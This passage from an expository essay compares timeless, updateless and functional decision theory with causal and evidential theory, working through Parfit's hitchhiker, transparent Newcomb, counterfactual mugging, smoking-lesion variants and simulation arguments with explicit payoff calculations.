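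However, Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows that the five and ten problem returns. Suppose one trader begins with most of the money and bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10. The bet is void if the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent consults the prices and takes the $5, so the trader gets its stake back and can make the same bet in the next round. No other trader has enough money to correct the price. A commenter replied that a market could solve this case by giving probability 1 to everything already proved. But the method was meant for decisions where such proofs aren't available.

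The standard solution is exploration, in which the agent takes each act at random with some small probability. Bets about the $10 bill are then sometimes settled, so the misleading trader loses money and the agent learns to take the $10 almost every time. However, if the agent makes many decisions, its random acts will occasionally be disastrous.

Exploration causes a subtler problem when somebody is predicting the agent. Suppose the agent keeps the bill it takes and also gets $100 multiplied by the probability a predictor assigned to it taking the $5. The predictor knows as much as the agent does, and neither can foresee when the agent will explore.

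| | Agent takes the $5 this time | Agent takes the $10 this time |
|---|---|---|
| It almost always takes the $5 | about $105 | about $110 |
| It almost always takes the $10 | about $5 | about $10 |

Whichever bill it usually takes, the agent calculates that taking the $10 bill earns $5 more, so it takes the $10 and ends up with about $10 a round instead of about $105. A functional agent would take the $5 if its graph showed that the prediction depended on its function.

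Exploration can't be made predictable to avoid this, because an agent that knew when it was about to explore could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its normal choices. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read her source code. She may go unpunished for one random theft, but she would not get the job if she had a settled habit of stealing.

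### Why data do not reveal logical arrows

Pearl's methods for finding causal arrows rely on variation. Over many days, a researcher can see that barometer readings and storms are correlated, and that the correlation disappears among days with the same air pressure. This narrows down the possible graphs, but the pattern would be the same if the barometer changed the pressure and the pressure caused the storm. To test that possibility, she can push the needle and see whether the pressure changes.

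Neither method works in mathematics. The product of 678 and 987 never varies, so there are no different values to compare with anything else, and nobody can change it to see how calculators' displays would respond. A programmer could make a calculator add the numbers instead, but she would then learn about a different function.

An agent's uncertainty can partly substitute for actual variation, as it did when Yudkowsky's observer expected two displays to match. But she can't determine the direction of dependence from her uncertainty. In Drescher's case, seeing the million makes her sure that her choice and the digit of pi are linked, but she can't infer from her probabilities that the digit should stay fixed when she supposes a different choice. Exploration is the closest thing to an experiment, but it measures the effect of an unpredictable act, and she needs to know the effect of a different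 function output.

In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky acknowledged that machines could learn only small causal networks and that uncertainty about logic made the task much harder. But he argued that a person can read the right graph off the story of Newcomb's problem, and he invited readers to suggest another that fitted the same facts. This works for stories that mention a predictor. Soares and Fallenstein consider an agent whose model of the world is accurate but consists of molecules, with no algorithms marked. They add that even a reliable way of finding exact copies would not be enough if an opponent matched the agent's action only 80% of the time or relied on an imperfect model of her.

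Garrabrant has since traced part of the trouble to the way Pearl's graphs handle abstraction. In Newcomb's problem, he wants an abstract model of the action to come before the filling of the boxes, and the physical action to come after. But the physical details determine the abstract description, so the arrow naturally runs from the detailed variable to the abstract one, opposite to the order he wants. Adding a second abstract variable at the start doesn't solve this, because nothing in the graph prevents the two from trading places. He leaves open how an agent could learn this "logical" order of events, so there is still no method for working out what would follow if a function had a different output.

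### Whether people already do it

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical", because people seem to cope with it. Mathematicians reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is presumably impossible. A functional agent may need much less than a general theory, since she only has to know how a particular forecast would change if her function returned something else. People often notice when someone is predicting them and take it into account.

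The comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it looks. A mathematician who supposes that a conjecture is false doesn't know whether it is. If she reaches a contradiction, she has refuted the supposition and can drop it. Fiona has to keep supposing that her function returns something else even when she is almost certain that it returns "one box".

People also have no trouble taking a $10 bill over a $5 bill. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that someone who knows she will take the $10 may believe something absurd about taking the $5, such as that she would have to have gone blind. This belief is harmless because the $5 still looks worse, whereas the program in their example fails because its absurd belief is about the better option. They conclude that human decision-making involves something that nobody yet understands. Perhaps people set themselves apart from the world and consider what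 each act would bring about, but a causal agent does the same, and she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Cases in which someone is predicted are a better test. A customer tempted to leave a debt unpaid may think that the shopkeeper would never have given credit to someone who would do that. This sounds like Fiona's reasoning, but the customer might only be imagining that she had a different character, which she could have had. When philosophers consider an explicit predictor, they disagree about what to do. Human practice is evidence that some workable heuristic exists, as Yudkowsky and Soares claim, but it doesn't show which hypotheticals the heuristic should produce.

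They also argue that causal theorists are no better off. If Carl is deterministic, there is only one act he can really perform, so he too imagines things that can't happen. This is a good answer to the objection that Fiona can't control a mathematical function, since in the same sense Carl can't control his act. But Carl's hypotheticals conflict only with the laws of physics and the state of the world before he chose. There are possible worlds where these differ and he takes one box, so we can use the standard account of counterfactuals to work out what would happen if he did. That account doesn't help with Fiona's hypothetical, because there is no possible world where her function returns "both".

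## How timeless, updateless and functional decision theory treat observations

In Newcomb's problem, Fiona chooses without knowing what is in box B. In other problems, the agent first sees something that the forecast of her choice helped cause, such as whether the box is full, and the theories differ on how she should use this information. A timeless agent revises her beliefs and then chooses. An updateless agent uses her initial beliefs to work out the best plan, and uses the observation only to find the part of the plan that applies. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares published, a functional agent also keeps her initial probabilities, but she chooses a single act by setting her function's output for the input she received.

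### Parfit's hitchhiker

Yudkowsky and Soares take the following problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers her a ride to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement but detects lies with 99% accuracy. The agent values her rescue at $1,000,000. The question is whether she should pay once she is in the city.

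Carl, the causal agent, doesn't pay once he is safe, because he has nothing to gain by it. Eve, the evidential agent, doesn't pay either. She takes one box in Newcomb's problem because her act is evidence about what the box contains, but in the city she already knows that the driver believed her, so paying would only be evidence that she is $1,000 poorer. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them there.

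Fiona compares two hypotheticals. If her function returns "pay" when she arrives, her promise is honest and the driver recognizes this with probability 0.99:

0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $989,010

If it returns "refuse", her promise is a lie, which the driver misses 1% of the time:

0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

So Fiona pays. A timeless agent pays too, even though she has updated her beliefs and is certain that she is in the city. Her graph shows why:

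Output of the agent's computation → Driver's forecast → Ride → Arrival

When she sets the output to "refuse", she recomputes everything downstream of it, including whether she arrives. In that hypothetical, she is probably still in the desert. If the first arrow has a probability of 99%, she gets the same two totals as Fiona.

### Two full boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a version of Newcomb's problem, due to Drescher, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if she predicts that the agent would leave box A behind after seeing both boxes full. If Carl and Eve see both boxes full, they condition on that observation and compare $1,001,000 for taking both with $1,000,000 for taking only box B, so they take both. Because the predictor can work this out, they will rarely see box B full.

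Fiona's graph contains two outputs of her decision function, one for the input "full" and one for the input "empty". The prediction depends on the first. It also determines what she sees, and therefore which of the two outputs controls her act. She is looking at a full box, so she sets FDT(P, G, full). Let *q* be her probability that she would take both boxes on seeing box B empty. Her average payoffs are then:

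| Output for "full" | Forecast correct (99%) | Forecast wrong (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| One box | Box B is full: $1,000,000 | Box B is empty: $1,000 × *q* |
| Both boxes | Box B is empty: $1,000 × *q* | Box B is full: $1,001,000 |

One-boxing on a full box is worth

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000*q* = $990,000 + $10*q*

and two-boxing is worth

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000*q* = $10,010 + $990*q*

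(The paper misprints $10,010 as "$110,00".) One-boxing is better by at least $979,010 whatever *q* is, so Fiona leaves the $1,000 behind. The best value of *q* is 1, because the predictor considers only what Fiona would do on seeing a full box, and her output for "empty" therefore affects only whether she picks up the $1,000 in box A. With *q* = 1 the totals are $990,010 and $11,000, and one-boxing is still better as long as the predictor's accuracy is above about 50.03%.

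Counting the $1,000 in her bank account, the hitchhiker ends up with $1,000,000 if the driver rescues her and she pays, $1,001,000 if the driver rescues her and she refuses, and $1,000 if the driver leaves her in the desert. In the transparent Newcomb problem, these are the payoffs for a one-boxer who sees a full box, a two-boxer who sees a full box, and anyone who sees an empty box and takes both. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore treat the two problems as equivalent, but they report that many people would pay the driver, while the most common view is that one should take both boxes.

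They suggest that the framing may explain the difference, since one story draws attention to the money and the other to death in the desert. Or moral considerations may influence people in the hitchhiker problem, because refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life. If the second explanation is right, the intuition that one should pay supports FDT less than it seems to, because people may be endorsing gratitude or honesty, which the problem leaves out of the agent's utilities.

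### Why the empty box still counts

When Fiona considers taking both boxes, she assigns a 99% chance to box B being empty, even though she can see that it is full. This seems odd, but she isn't doubting her eyes, because she doesn't have to believe the hypotheticals she considers.

Fiona starts from the fact that she is now running the procedure she runs on seeing a full box. The predictor examined that procedure before filling the boxes. If the procedure returned "both", the predictor would probably have left box B empty. Fiona would then have seen an empty box, and her output for "empty" would have determined what she did instead. She therefore considers how each output affects the forecast as well as what she does now.

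One formula in the paper obscures this. The general rule for FDT contains no term for conditioning on observations, but when Yudkowsky and Soares apply it to the transparent boxes they write the quantity that Fiona maximizes as

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, full) = *a*), Obs = full)

If she set the output and then conditioned on "Obs = full", both hypotheticals would contain a full box. She would compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000, just as Carl does, and take both boxes. The calculation that comes after the formula in the paper does not use the extra term and fits the general rule, so the term seems to be a mistake.

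In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz accepts that one-boxers usually leave with more money in this problem, but he holds that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees the agent $1,000 more than following FDT's advice to take one. The two sides agree about every payoff, but Schwarz evaluates the act in the situation the agent knows she is in, while Yudkowsky and Soares evaluate the output across all the situations it affects, including ones she can see did not happen.

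### Dai's updateless agent

Wei Dai built that second way of evaluating into his 2009 proposal, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The agent is a program, S, that receives an input X and returns an output Y. Dai treats the universe as a larger program that runs S. Since the agent may not know which program describes its universe, its designer gives it a list of candidates and a utility function over the ways they might run. If what happens in one candidate doesn't affect how much the agent values what happens in another, the designer can express these preferences with a probability for each program and a utility for each way it might run.

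When S receives X, it considers each possible output Y and works out how the programs would run if S returned Y on that input. It then returns the output with the highest value of

Σ P_Y(E) × U(E)

where E is a combined history of all the programs and P_Y(E) is the probability of that history if S returns Y. A subroutine that Dai calls "mathematical intuition" supplies these probabilities. He leaves open how it would work.

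S uses the input to identify which of its outputs it is now choosing, but not to revise the probabilities of the programs. If a program never runs S on X, and nothing else in it depends on what S returns for X, it contributes the same amount to the expected utility of every option. S can therefore ignore that program without setting its probability to zero.

Dai shows with an urn that such an agent can still learn from experience. The urn contains five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes out. Suppose the first ball is red. The balls can come out in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and half of these begin with a red ball. The agent's output for the input "red" affects its score only in those 1,814,400 orders. The second ball is red in 806,400 of them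 and white in 1,008,000, so the agent should state the probability *p* that maximizes

806,400 × log *p* + 1,008,000 × log(1 − *p*)

The best value is 806,400 / 1,814,400 = 4/9. An agent who updated on the first draw would give the same answer, because four of the remaining nine balls are red. As with the umbrella, not updating makes a difference only if the agent's output for one observation also affects cases where she observes something else.

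### Counterfactual mugging

According to *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced the best-known case of this kind in March 2009, five months before Dai's post. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. After explaining all this, she shows the agent that the coin has landed tails, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

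With a perfect predictor, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. Dai writes the case as a short program in which the agent begins with $100. An agent that would pay ends with nothing on one side of the coin and $10,100 on the other, for an average of $5,050. An agent that would refuse ends with $100 either way, so the difference is again $4,950. (Dai's agent pays on heads, which doesn't change the sum.)

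An updateless agent would still pay if the predictor were much less reliable than this. If paying raises the chance of a "pay" forecast by *m*, it brings in 0.5 × $10,000*m* = $5,000*m* on average and costs 0.5 × $100 = $50 on average. The agent therefore pays if *m* is more than 0.01. For a predictor who is equally accurate about payers and refusers, this means an accuracy above 50.5%.

The causal and evidential agents refuse because, after tails, paying would only lose them $100. But *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that they would have seen the value of agreeing to pay if asked before the toss. Learning the result changes whether they prefer to pay, even though their goals stay the same.

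TDT and UDT give different advice here. In the hitchhiker problem, the timeless agent learned that the driver had rescued her. That fact is downstream of her output, so she recomputed it when she imagined refusing. In the mugging she learns how a coin landed, and no arrow runs from her output to the coin:

Output of the agent's computation → Forecast → Prize ← Coin

She therefore treats the coin as having landed tails in both hypotheticals. The forecast still changes with her output, but there is no prize on tails whatever the forecast is. She compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses to pay. The updateless agent keeps the probability of tails at one half and pays.

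*UDT1.01*, the first post in a 2024 series on updateless theory, names the two kinds of influence. A choice has "retroactive" effects if someone's forecast of it changed what happened in the agent's own past, as in the hitchhiker problem. It has "cross-branch" effects if the forecast changes what happens in a course of events the agent is not in, as in the mugging. A timeless agent takes retroactive effects into account, but once she has updated on the coin, she assigns the heads branch a probability of zero and so gives no weight to the effects of her choice there.

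Her refusal counts against Yudkowsky's claim that TDT is reflectively consistent. Before the toss, a binding commitment to pay would be worth $4,950 to a timeless agent, so she would buy one at any lower price. Yudkowsky had objected to causal theory because its followers need such precommitments. The case also seems to fall within his class of decision-determined problems, because the predictor considers only what the agent would do on tails and ignores how she reaches her decision.

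FDT as published agrees with UDT. Counterfactual mugging isn't among the nine dilemmas in the 2017 paper, but FDT's general rule covers it. Fiona, the FDT agent, sets FDT(P, G, tails) and keeps the probability of tails at one half, so her expected payoff is $4,950 for paying and nothing for refusing. If she also conditioned on seeing tails, as the stray term from the transparent boxes would require, she would refuse, as the timeless agent does.

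Whether paying is rational depends on whether an agent has reason to give weight to a branch she knows is not real. *Another attempt to explain UDT* answers that her decision affects both branches, that the two have equal weight, and that learning which one she is in changes neither fact. This describes the theory accurately, but it won't persuade someone who thinks the heads branch lost its weight when the coin landed. Dai's framework treats the weights as part of what the agent cares about. That makes paying consistent, but it gives someone who cares only about her actual winnings no reason to care about the other branch.

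*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* moves the question outside decision theory. It treats verdicts like this one as a matter of something like "cooperating with your past self", and aims to make them acceptable to people who find them absurd. On this reading, an agent who has seen tails can admit that paying does nothing for her now and still pay, because her earlier self would have wanted her to. She still needs a reason to defer to that earlier self, who did not know how the coin would land. (Functional theorists themselves disagree about a variant that replaces the coin with a mathematical fact.)

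### Acts and policies

Dai's first version, now called UDT1.0, has the agent choose the best output for the input it has received. Dai had assumed that an agent doing this for each input would end up with the best overall strategy, as he explains in a comment on *UDT1.01*. He later found an apparent counterexample and published a correction in February 2010.

His example is a game for two copies of the same program. One copy receives the input "1" and the other receives "2", and each must return A or B without communicating. Both want to maximize their combined winnings.

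| Output for "1" | Output for "2" | Total for the two copies |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

The copy that receives "1" knows that it should return something different from the other copy, but it doesn't know what the other will return. If it thinks A and B are equally likely, each option is worth $10. The copy that receives "2" is in the same position. If both copies break the tie alphabetically, they both return A and get nothing. Knowing that they run the same program doesn't help, because their inputs differ.

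The corrected version, UDT1.1, chooses a whole policy. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal statement. Before looking at its input, the program goes through every function *f* from inputs to outputs and calculates

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E)

where M(*f*, E) is the probability of history E if the program implements *f*. It finds the function *f*\* with the highest total and then returns *f*\*(X). In the game, two policies are worth $20. Both copies go through the same list in the same order and break the tie in the same way, so both settle on, say, "A for 1 and B for 2". One then returns A and the other returns B.

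A defender of UDT1.0 could build the right expectations into its mathematical intuition. If the copy with input "1" were sure that the other copy would return B, it would return A, and if the other copy were sure that the first would return A, it would return B. This works, but whoever supplies those expectations has to solve the problem first.

The problem can also arise without ties. Suppose "A for 1 and B for 2" still pays $20, while "B for 1 and A for 2" pays only $10. If each copy expects the second arrangement, neither can gain by changing its own output, since the total would drop to zero. *UDT1.01* compares the agent's situations to players in a game who all want the same thing. Even such players can get stuck in an arrangement that none can improve alone, although they could do better by changing together.

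Published FDT has this weakness too. When Fiona receives "1", she sets FDT(P, G, 1) and keeps her existing probabilities for FDT(P, G, 2). If *s* is her probability that the second output is B, returning A is worth $20*s* and returning B is worth $20 × (1 − *s*). Her choice depends on *s*, whereas *q* made no difference in the transparent Newcomb problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the policy version, which avoids this because the agent sets the node for her whole function to a policy and then applies that policy to her input.

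| | TDT | UDT1.0 | UDT1.1 | FDT as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent chooses | An act | An act for the input received | A policy | An act for the input received |
| What she sets or supposes | Sets the output of her computation | Supposes that her program returns a given output for this input | Supposes that her program implements a given policy | Sets her function's output for this input |
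| What happens to the observation | She conditions on it, then recomputes whatever is downstream of her output | It identifies the output she is choosing | She applies the chosen policy to it | It identifies the node she sets |
| Hitchhiker and transparent boxes | Pays; takes one box | Pays; takes one box | Pays; takes one box | Pays; takes one box |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuses | Pays | Pays | Pays |
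| Two copies with different inputs | May fail | May fail | Succeeds | May fail |

### What a complete policy costs

UDT1.1 gives the best advice as judged by the agent's initial beliefs, but no real agent could compute that advice in a complicated world. *UDT1.01* counts the policies for an agent who receives one of a fixed set of observations at each step. With two possible observations, two possible acts and three steps, there are seven histories after which she may have to act, so there are 2⁷ = 128 policies. With ten steps, there are 1,023 such histories and 2¹⁰²³ policies, a number with 308 digits.

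A better search method would not remove the difficulty in general. For any policy, one can describe an environment that rewards agents who follow exactly that policy and punishes all others. An agent who thinks all such environments are possible has no shortcut for finding the policy that her own environment rewards.

Before seeing anything, the updateless agent must also have beliefs about how the world would respond to every policy she might adopt, including which predictors exist and how well they can forecast her. An ordinary agent would learn these things as she went along. The updateless agent can plan to respond to what she sees, but the plan will be bad if her initial beliefs are bad. This causes no trouble in the mugging, because the story specifies the coin, the payoffs and the predictor. *UDT1.01* proposes restricting the theory to environments with more structure and looking for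 an algorithm that can learn which kind of environment it is in.

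## Agents unsure which algorithm they run, or where

In the cases so far, Fiona always knew which decision function she was running, even when she didn't know what was in a box. The smoking lesion problem is different because the lesion changes what people want, and an agent's decision function depends on what she wants. An agent who can't tell whether she has the lesion therefore can't tell which function she is running.

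### Fiona and the smoking lesion

Yudkowsky and Soares give Fiona two possible utility functions. If she has the lesion, smoking is worth $1,000 to her. If she doesn't, smoking costs her $1. Each utility function yields its own decision function. Call them *S* for people with the lesion and *R* for everyone else. The lesion determines which one controls what she does:

Outputs of *S* and *R* → Act ← Lesion → Cancer

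Suppose Fiona has the lesion, and so runs *S*, but can't find this out by introspection. Let *p* be her probability of having the lesion and *q* her probability that *R* returns "smoke". With the stakes and risks as before, her chance of escaping cancer is worth $10,000 if she has the lesion and $990,000 if she doesn't. If *S* returns "smoke", her expected utility is

*p* × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)

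and if *S* returns "refrain", it is

*p* × $10,000 + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)

Smoking is better by *p* × $1,000, or $200 if *p* is 0.2, because the output of *S* makes a difference only if she has the lesion and doesn't affect whether she has it. Carl also smokes, but he counts the full $1,000 because he sets his physical act.

Without the lesion, Fiona would run *R*, and by the same reasoning, refraining would be worth (1 − *p*) × $1 more than smoking. The correct value of *q* is therefore 0, and Fiona smokes exactly when she has the lesion.

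Oddly, in the part of her calculation that covers not having the lesion, she still values smoking at $1,000, although she would dislike it without the lesion. She does so because she evaluates everything with the utility function she has, without knowing which one that is. This doesn't affect her choice here, because that part is the same in both hypotheticals.

### Why the problem is confused

After solving the problem, Yudkowsky and Soares call it "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. They agree with Eells's objection that making someone choose without knowing her own desires is contrived.

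They also think it treats evidential theory unfairly. If everyone reasoned as Eve does, nobody would smoke, and smoking could not be a sign of the lesion. For her beliefs to be accurate, she would have to live among people who decide differently from her, without knowing it. Fiona doesn't have this second problem, since a population of Fionas would produce the correlation in the story.

Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017) tries to repair the smoking lesion problem. A factory makes equal numbers of two kinds of robot, those that like smoking and those that don't. Smoking is worth 10 to the smoke-lovers and −1 to the others, and being destroyed is worth −100 to both kinds. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. Each robot has one module that holds its beliefs and another that combines those beliefs with its utility function to choose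 an act. The first module has no access to the utility function or to the workings of the second, so a robot can learn its preferences only by observing its own actions.

When evidential robots occasionally act at random, only some of the smoke-lovers choose to smoke. If they all smoked, smoking would be a near-certain sign of destruction and they would stop, but if they all chose to refrain, smoking would indicate nothing and they would start. A commenter calculated that, with equal numbers of each kind, the smoke-lovers smoke 1.5 times as often as the others, who smoke only at random. A robot that smokes is then a smoke-lover with probability 0.6, so a smoke-lover expects 10 − 60 = −50 from smoking and −50 from refraining. Since random acts are rare, nearly all the smoke-lovers refrain, which loses them 10 units of utility and doesn't stop the hunter from destroying them.

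A causal smoke-lover smokes, and so does a functional one if it reasons as Fiona did, because the hunter isn't predicting anybody. Demski argues that choosing a policy in advance wouldn't help the evidential robots, since they have no earlier, more ignorant standpoint worth returning to. He admits that the robots are badly designed, but he doesn't think their ignorance about themselves is unrealistic for AI systems or for people unsure of their own values.

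Another commenter changed the payoffs so that the causal robot does badly. A smoke-lover now values smoking at 10 if the hunter will destroy it and at −90 if not, and refraining is worth 0. A causal smoke-lover that gives itself a 50% chance of being a smoke-lover calculates 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and refrains. An evidential smoke-lover reasons that only smoke-lovers would smoke, so it expects about 10, smokes, and gets 10 because it is a smoke-lover.

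Fiona's method also leads to smoking here. The output of *S* controls the act only in smoke-lovers, so returning "smoke" adds 0.5 × 10 = 5. But a third commenter defended the causal robot by retelling the story with a magic sword that helps good people and torments evil ones. Someone who lives among many evil people and can't tell whether she is good or evil seems right to leave the sword alone. If she takes it because only a good person's reasoning would recommend taking it, she is using information about herself that she is supposed to lack. The same complaint applies to Fiona, because her beliefs leave open whether she runs *S* or *R*, but her procedure sets the output of *S*, which is the right one, and so in effect gives her more self-knowledge than the story does.

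### Murder Lesion

Levinstein and Soares discuss a related case from a 2012 paper by Joyce. An agent has a gun aimed at a despot and cares only about how her fellow citizens will fare. Some people have a lesion that strengthens their nerve but makes their hands shake. If they shoot, they miss, and the angry despot makes life much worse. People without the lesion seldom shoot but always hit when they do.

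| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 20% | 80% |
| Proportion who shoot | 80% | 10% |
| Payoff from shooting | −30 | 10 |
| Payoff from not shooting | 0 | 0 |

People with the lesion who shoot make up 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of the population, and people without it who shoot make up 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. Two thirds of those who shoot therefore have the lesion. An agent who conditions on shooting expects ⅔ × (−30) + ⅓ × 10 = −16.7, so she does not shoot. An agent who uses the lesion's 20% rate in the population expects 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so she shoots.

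A causal agent can't keep using the bare rate, because as she becomes more confident that she will shoot, she becomes more confident that she has the lesion, which makes shooting less attractive. In the version of causal theory Joyce defends, she deliberates until she is indifferent, which happens when her probability of having the lesion is 25%. Levinstein and Soares assume that she then chooses with a mental coin weighted to match her beliefs, and conclude that she shoots a quarter of the time. This is correct if nearly everyone who shoots has the lesion and nearly everyone else doesn't, in which case she averages −7.5, while someone who never shoots gets 0. With the rates in the table, she would shoot about 32% of the time.

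A lesion can't change a function's output, just as the chewing gum gene couldn't. FDT's graph therefore can't be made by taking the causal graph and replacing the agent's act with the output of her decision function, because an arrow would then run from the lesion to the output. Levinstein and Soares conclude that something besides FDT must help determine whether people shoot, and that the story doesn't specify what.

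They offer one way to fill the gap. Everybody is born with one of two algorithms. One shoots automatically with probability *y*, and the other abstains automatically with probability *y*. The rest of the time, both do whatever FDT recommends. A person with the lesion has the shooting algorithm with probability *x*, and a person without it has the abstaining algorithm with probability *x*. FDT's recommendation then makes a difference with probability 1 − *y*, whether or not the person has the lesion. Recommending "abstain" adds nothing, and recommending "shoot" adds

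(1 − *y*) × [0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10] = 2 − 2*y*

FDT therefore recommends shooting. Levinstein and Soares accept that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, but attribute this to factors that FDT doesn't control.

But the model doesn't fit the story's figures. If FDT recommends shooting, the proportion who shoot is 1 − *y* + *xy* among people with the lesion and 1 − *y* + (1 − *x*)*y* among the rest. These proportions add up to 2 − *y*. In the story they add up to 0.9, so *y* would have to be 1.1, which is impossible for a probability. The figures fit if FDT recommends abstaining and *y* is 0.9, but with that value FDT recommends shooting. The statistics could come from people who follow some other theory, but then the agent, like Eve, is judging herself by a population that decides differently from her.

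The model also assumes that the lesion has no effect on how often people act on FDT's advice. The story suggests otherwise, since the lesion strengthens people's nerve. Suppose that everyone who gets the advice "shoot" tries to follow it, and that 80% of people with the lesion manage to pull the trigger but only 10% of the others do. Recommending "shoot" is then worth

0.2 × 0.8 × (−30) + 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = −4.8 + 0.8 = −4

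and FDT recommends abstaining. Levinstein and Soares allow that different details produce different problems with different solutions, and say that none they know of is a problem for FDT. That may be so, but it leaves FDT with no verdict on Murder Lesion until someone adds a mechanism, and the natural mechanisms lead to opposite verdicts.

### People who follow the theory only sometimes

People would presumably follow FDT imperfectly at best, but this hardly matters in Levinstein and Soares's model. If FDT controls a person's choice only a tenth of the time, shooting is better by 0.2 instead of 2, so the advice is the same. The advice depends only on what happens when FDT controls the choice, provided that those occasions are not themselves evidence of something important, as they were when the lesion affected people's nerve.

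A predictor complicates this, because FDT's recommendation can then depend on how often the agent reasons by FDT. Suppose someone reasons by FDT on 20% of the occasions when she faces Newcomb's problem, and otherwise takes both boxes out of habit. If the predictor can foresee which occasions are which, she should take one box whenever she reasons by FDT. But suppose the predictor knows only her overall tendency, and fills box B if she is more likely than not to take one box. Even if she took one box every time she reasoned by FDT, she would still take both boxes 80% of the time, so box B is empty and FDT recommends taking both boxes to get the $1,000. If she reasoned by FDT on 60% of occasions, taking one box on those occasions would lead the predictor to fill box B every time, even when she acted out of habit, so FDT would recommend one-boxing.

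So a half-hearted follower can't simply copy what a perfect one would do. She has to include her own unreliability in the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a person could outperform both CDT and EDT by following CDT on some days and EDT on others, and they count this against both theories. Someone who switched this way would raise the same difficulty for FDT, because a predictor who studied her would forecast her switching as well as her reasoning on any given day.

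More generally, Demski finds it plausible that causal and evidential theory would agree for an agent who could condition on everything that goes into her decision. An agent who can't do this may mistake the causes of her choice for its consequences, and cutting the arrows into the choice would correct the mistake. He presents this as an intuition that still needs a proof, and he uses the robots as a test case. The reversed payoffs make it doubtful that cutting the arrows always helps.

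### Perhaps she is the simulation

An agent can also know exactly which function she runs and not know where she is running it. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor might make her forecast by simulating the agent in detail. The simulated agent would see two boxes and hear the same explanation, so an agent facing the boxes can't rule out being the simulation. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a causal agent should therefore take one box. (Radford Neal and Scott Aaronson had discussed the idea earlier.)

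The simulated agent chooses first, the predictor fills or empties the box accordingly, and then the real agent chooses, so the argument involves no influence on the past. If the agent is the simulation, her choice causes the box to be full or empty in the ordinary way. One commenter compares her uncertainty to that of someone who knows she descends from a famous person but not whether she is a grandchild or a great-grandchild, and causal theory has no special trouble with such cases.

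Suppose the agent thinks she is equally likely to be simulated or real, and wants the real agent to get as much money as possible. She treats the other agent's choice as independent of her own and considers both options equally likely.

| | If she is the simulation | If she is real | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,500 | $500,000 | $750,250 |
| Takes both boxes | $500 | $501,000 | $250,750 |

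One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if she is the simulation and loses $1,000 if she is real. She should therefore take one box if her probability of being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001, whatever she thinks the other agent will do.

The argument extends to counterfactual mugging, where the timeless agent refused to pay. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent only if the coin lands heads, and tells the simulation that it landed tails. A causal agent who hears "tails" then has an even chance of being the simulation, so paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. The updateless agent calculates the same figure, but the causal agent reaches it without giving any weight to a branch she knows is unreal.

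The argument fails, however, if the agent cares only about her own winnings. The simulation presumably vanishes once it has chosen, so it gains nothing by filling a box for somebody else. Only the case where the agent is real then matters to her, and in that case she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* acknowledges that the argument may break down because it assumes she cares about more than her own winnings, though a designer might want to build an agent that does.

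It also requires the predictor to use something the agent might be, such as a simulation of her. The post claims that a reliable predictor almost certainly has to simulate, because an agent could exploit any mental process the predictor failed to capture, for instance by choosing "at random" in her head. This is plausible for an agent who is trying to outwit the predictor. But most people facing the boxes would have a settled view, and a predictor might forecast their choices well enough from an interview or a page of notes, neither of which an agent could mistake for herself. A predictor who proved what a program would do from its code might not need to run it either.

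A functional agent doesn't need to settle where she is, because she treats the simulation's choice as varying with hers either way.

| Predictor's method and agent's goal | Causal agent who may be simulated | Functional agent |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed simulation; she cares about the real agent's money | One box | One box |
| Detailed simulation; she cares only about her own money | Both boxes | One box |
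| Proof from her code, with no simulation | Both boxes | One box |
| Gene test | Both boxes | Both boxes |

The functional agent who cares only about her own money takes one box because, if she is real, the simulation's choice will have matched hers. This requires the simulation to have the same goals, in the sense that each of them wants money for herself. If the predictor had given the simulation different goals, it would be running a different function, and the agent would need another reason to think that the simulation's choice depended on hers.

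## Where functional decision theory departs from causal and evidential theory

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, functional decision theory differs from causal and evidential theory in what an agent changes when she imagines acting differently. An evidential agent changes everything correlated with her act, while a causal agent changes only the act's effects. A functional agent lets the choice of a simulation of her vary with her own but holds her genes fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the evidential agent keeps too many correlations and the causal agent too few, and they support each criticism with problems in which they think the older theory plainly fails.

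### The cosmic ray problem

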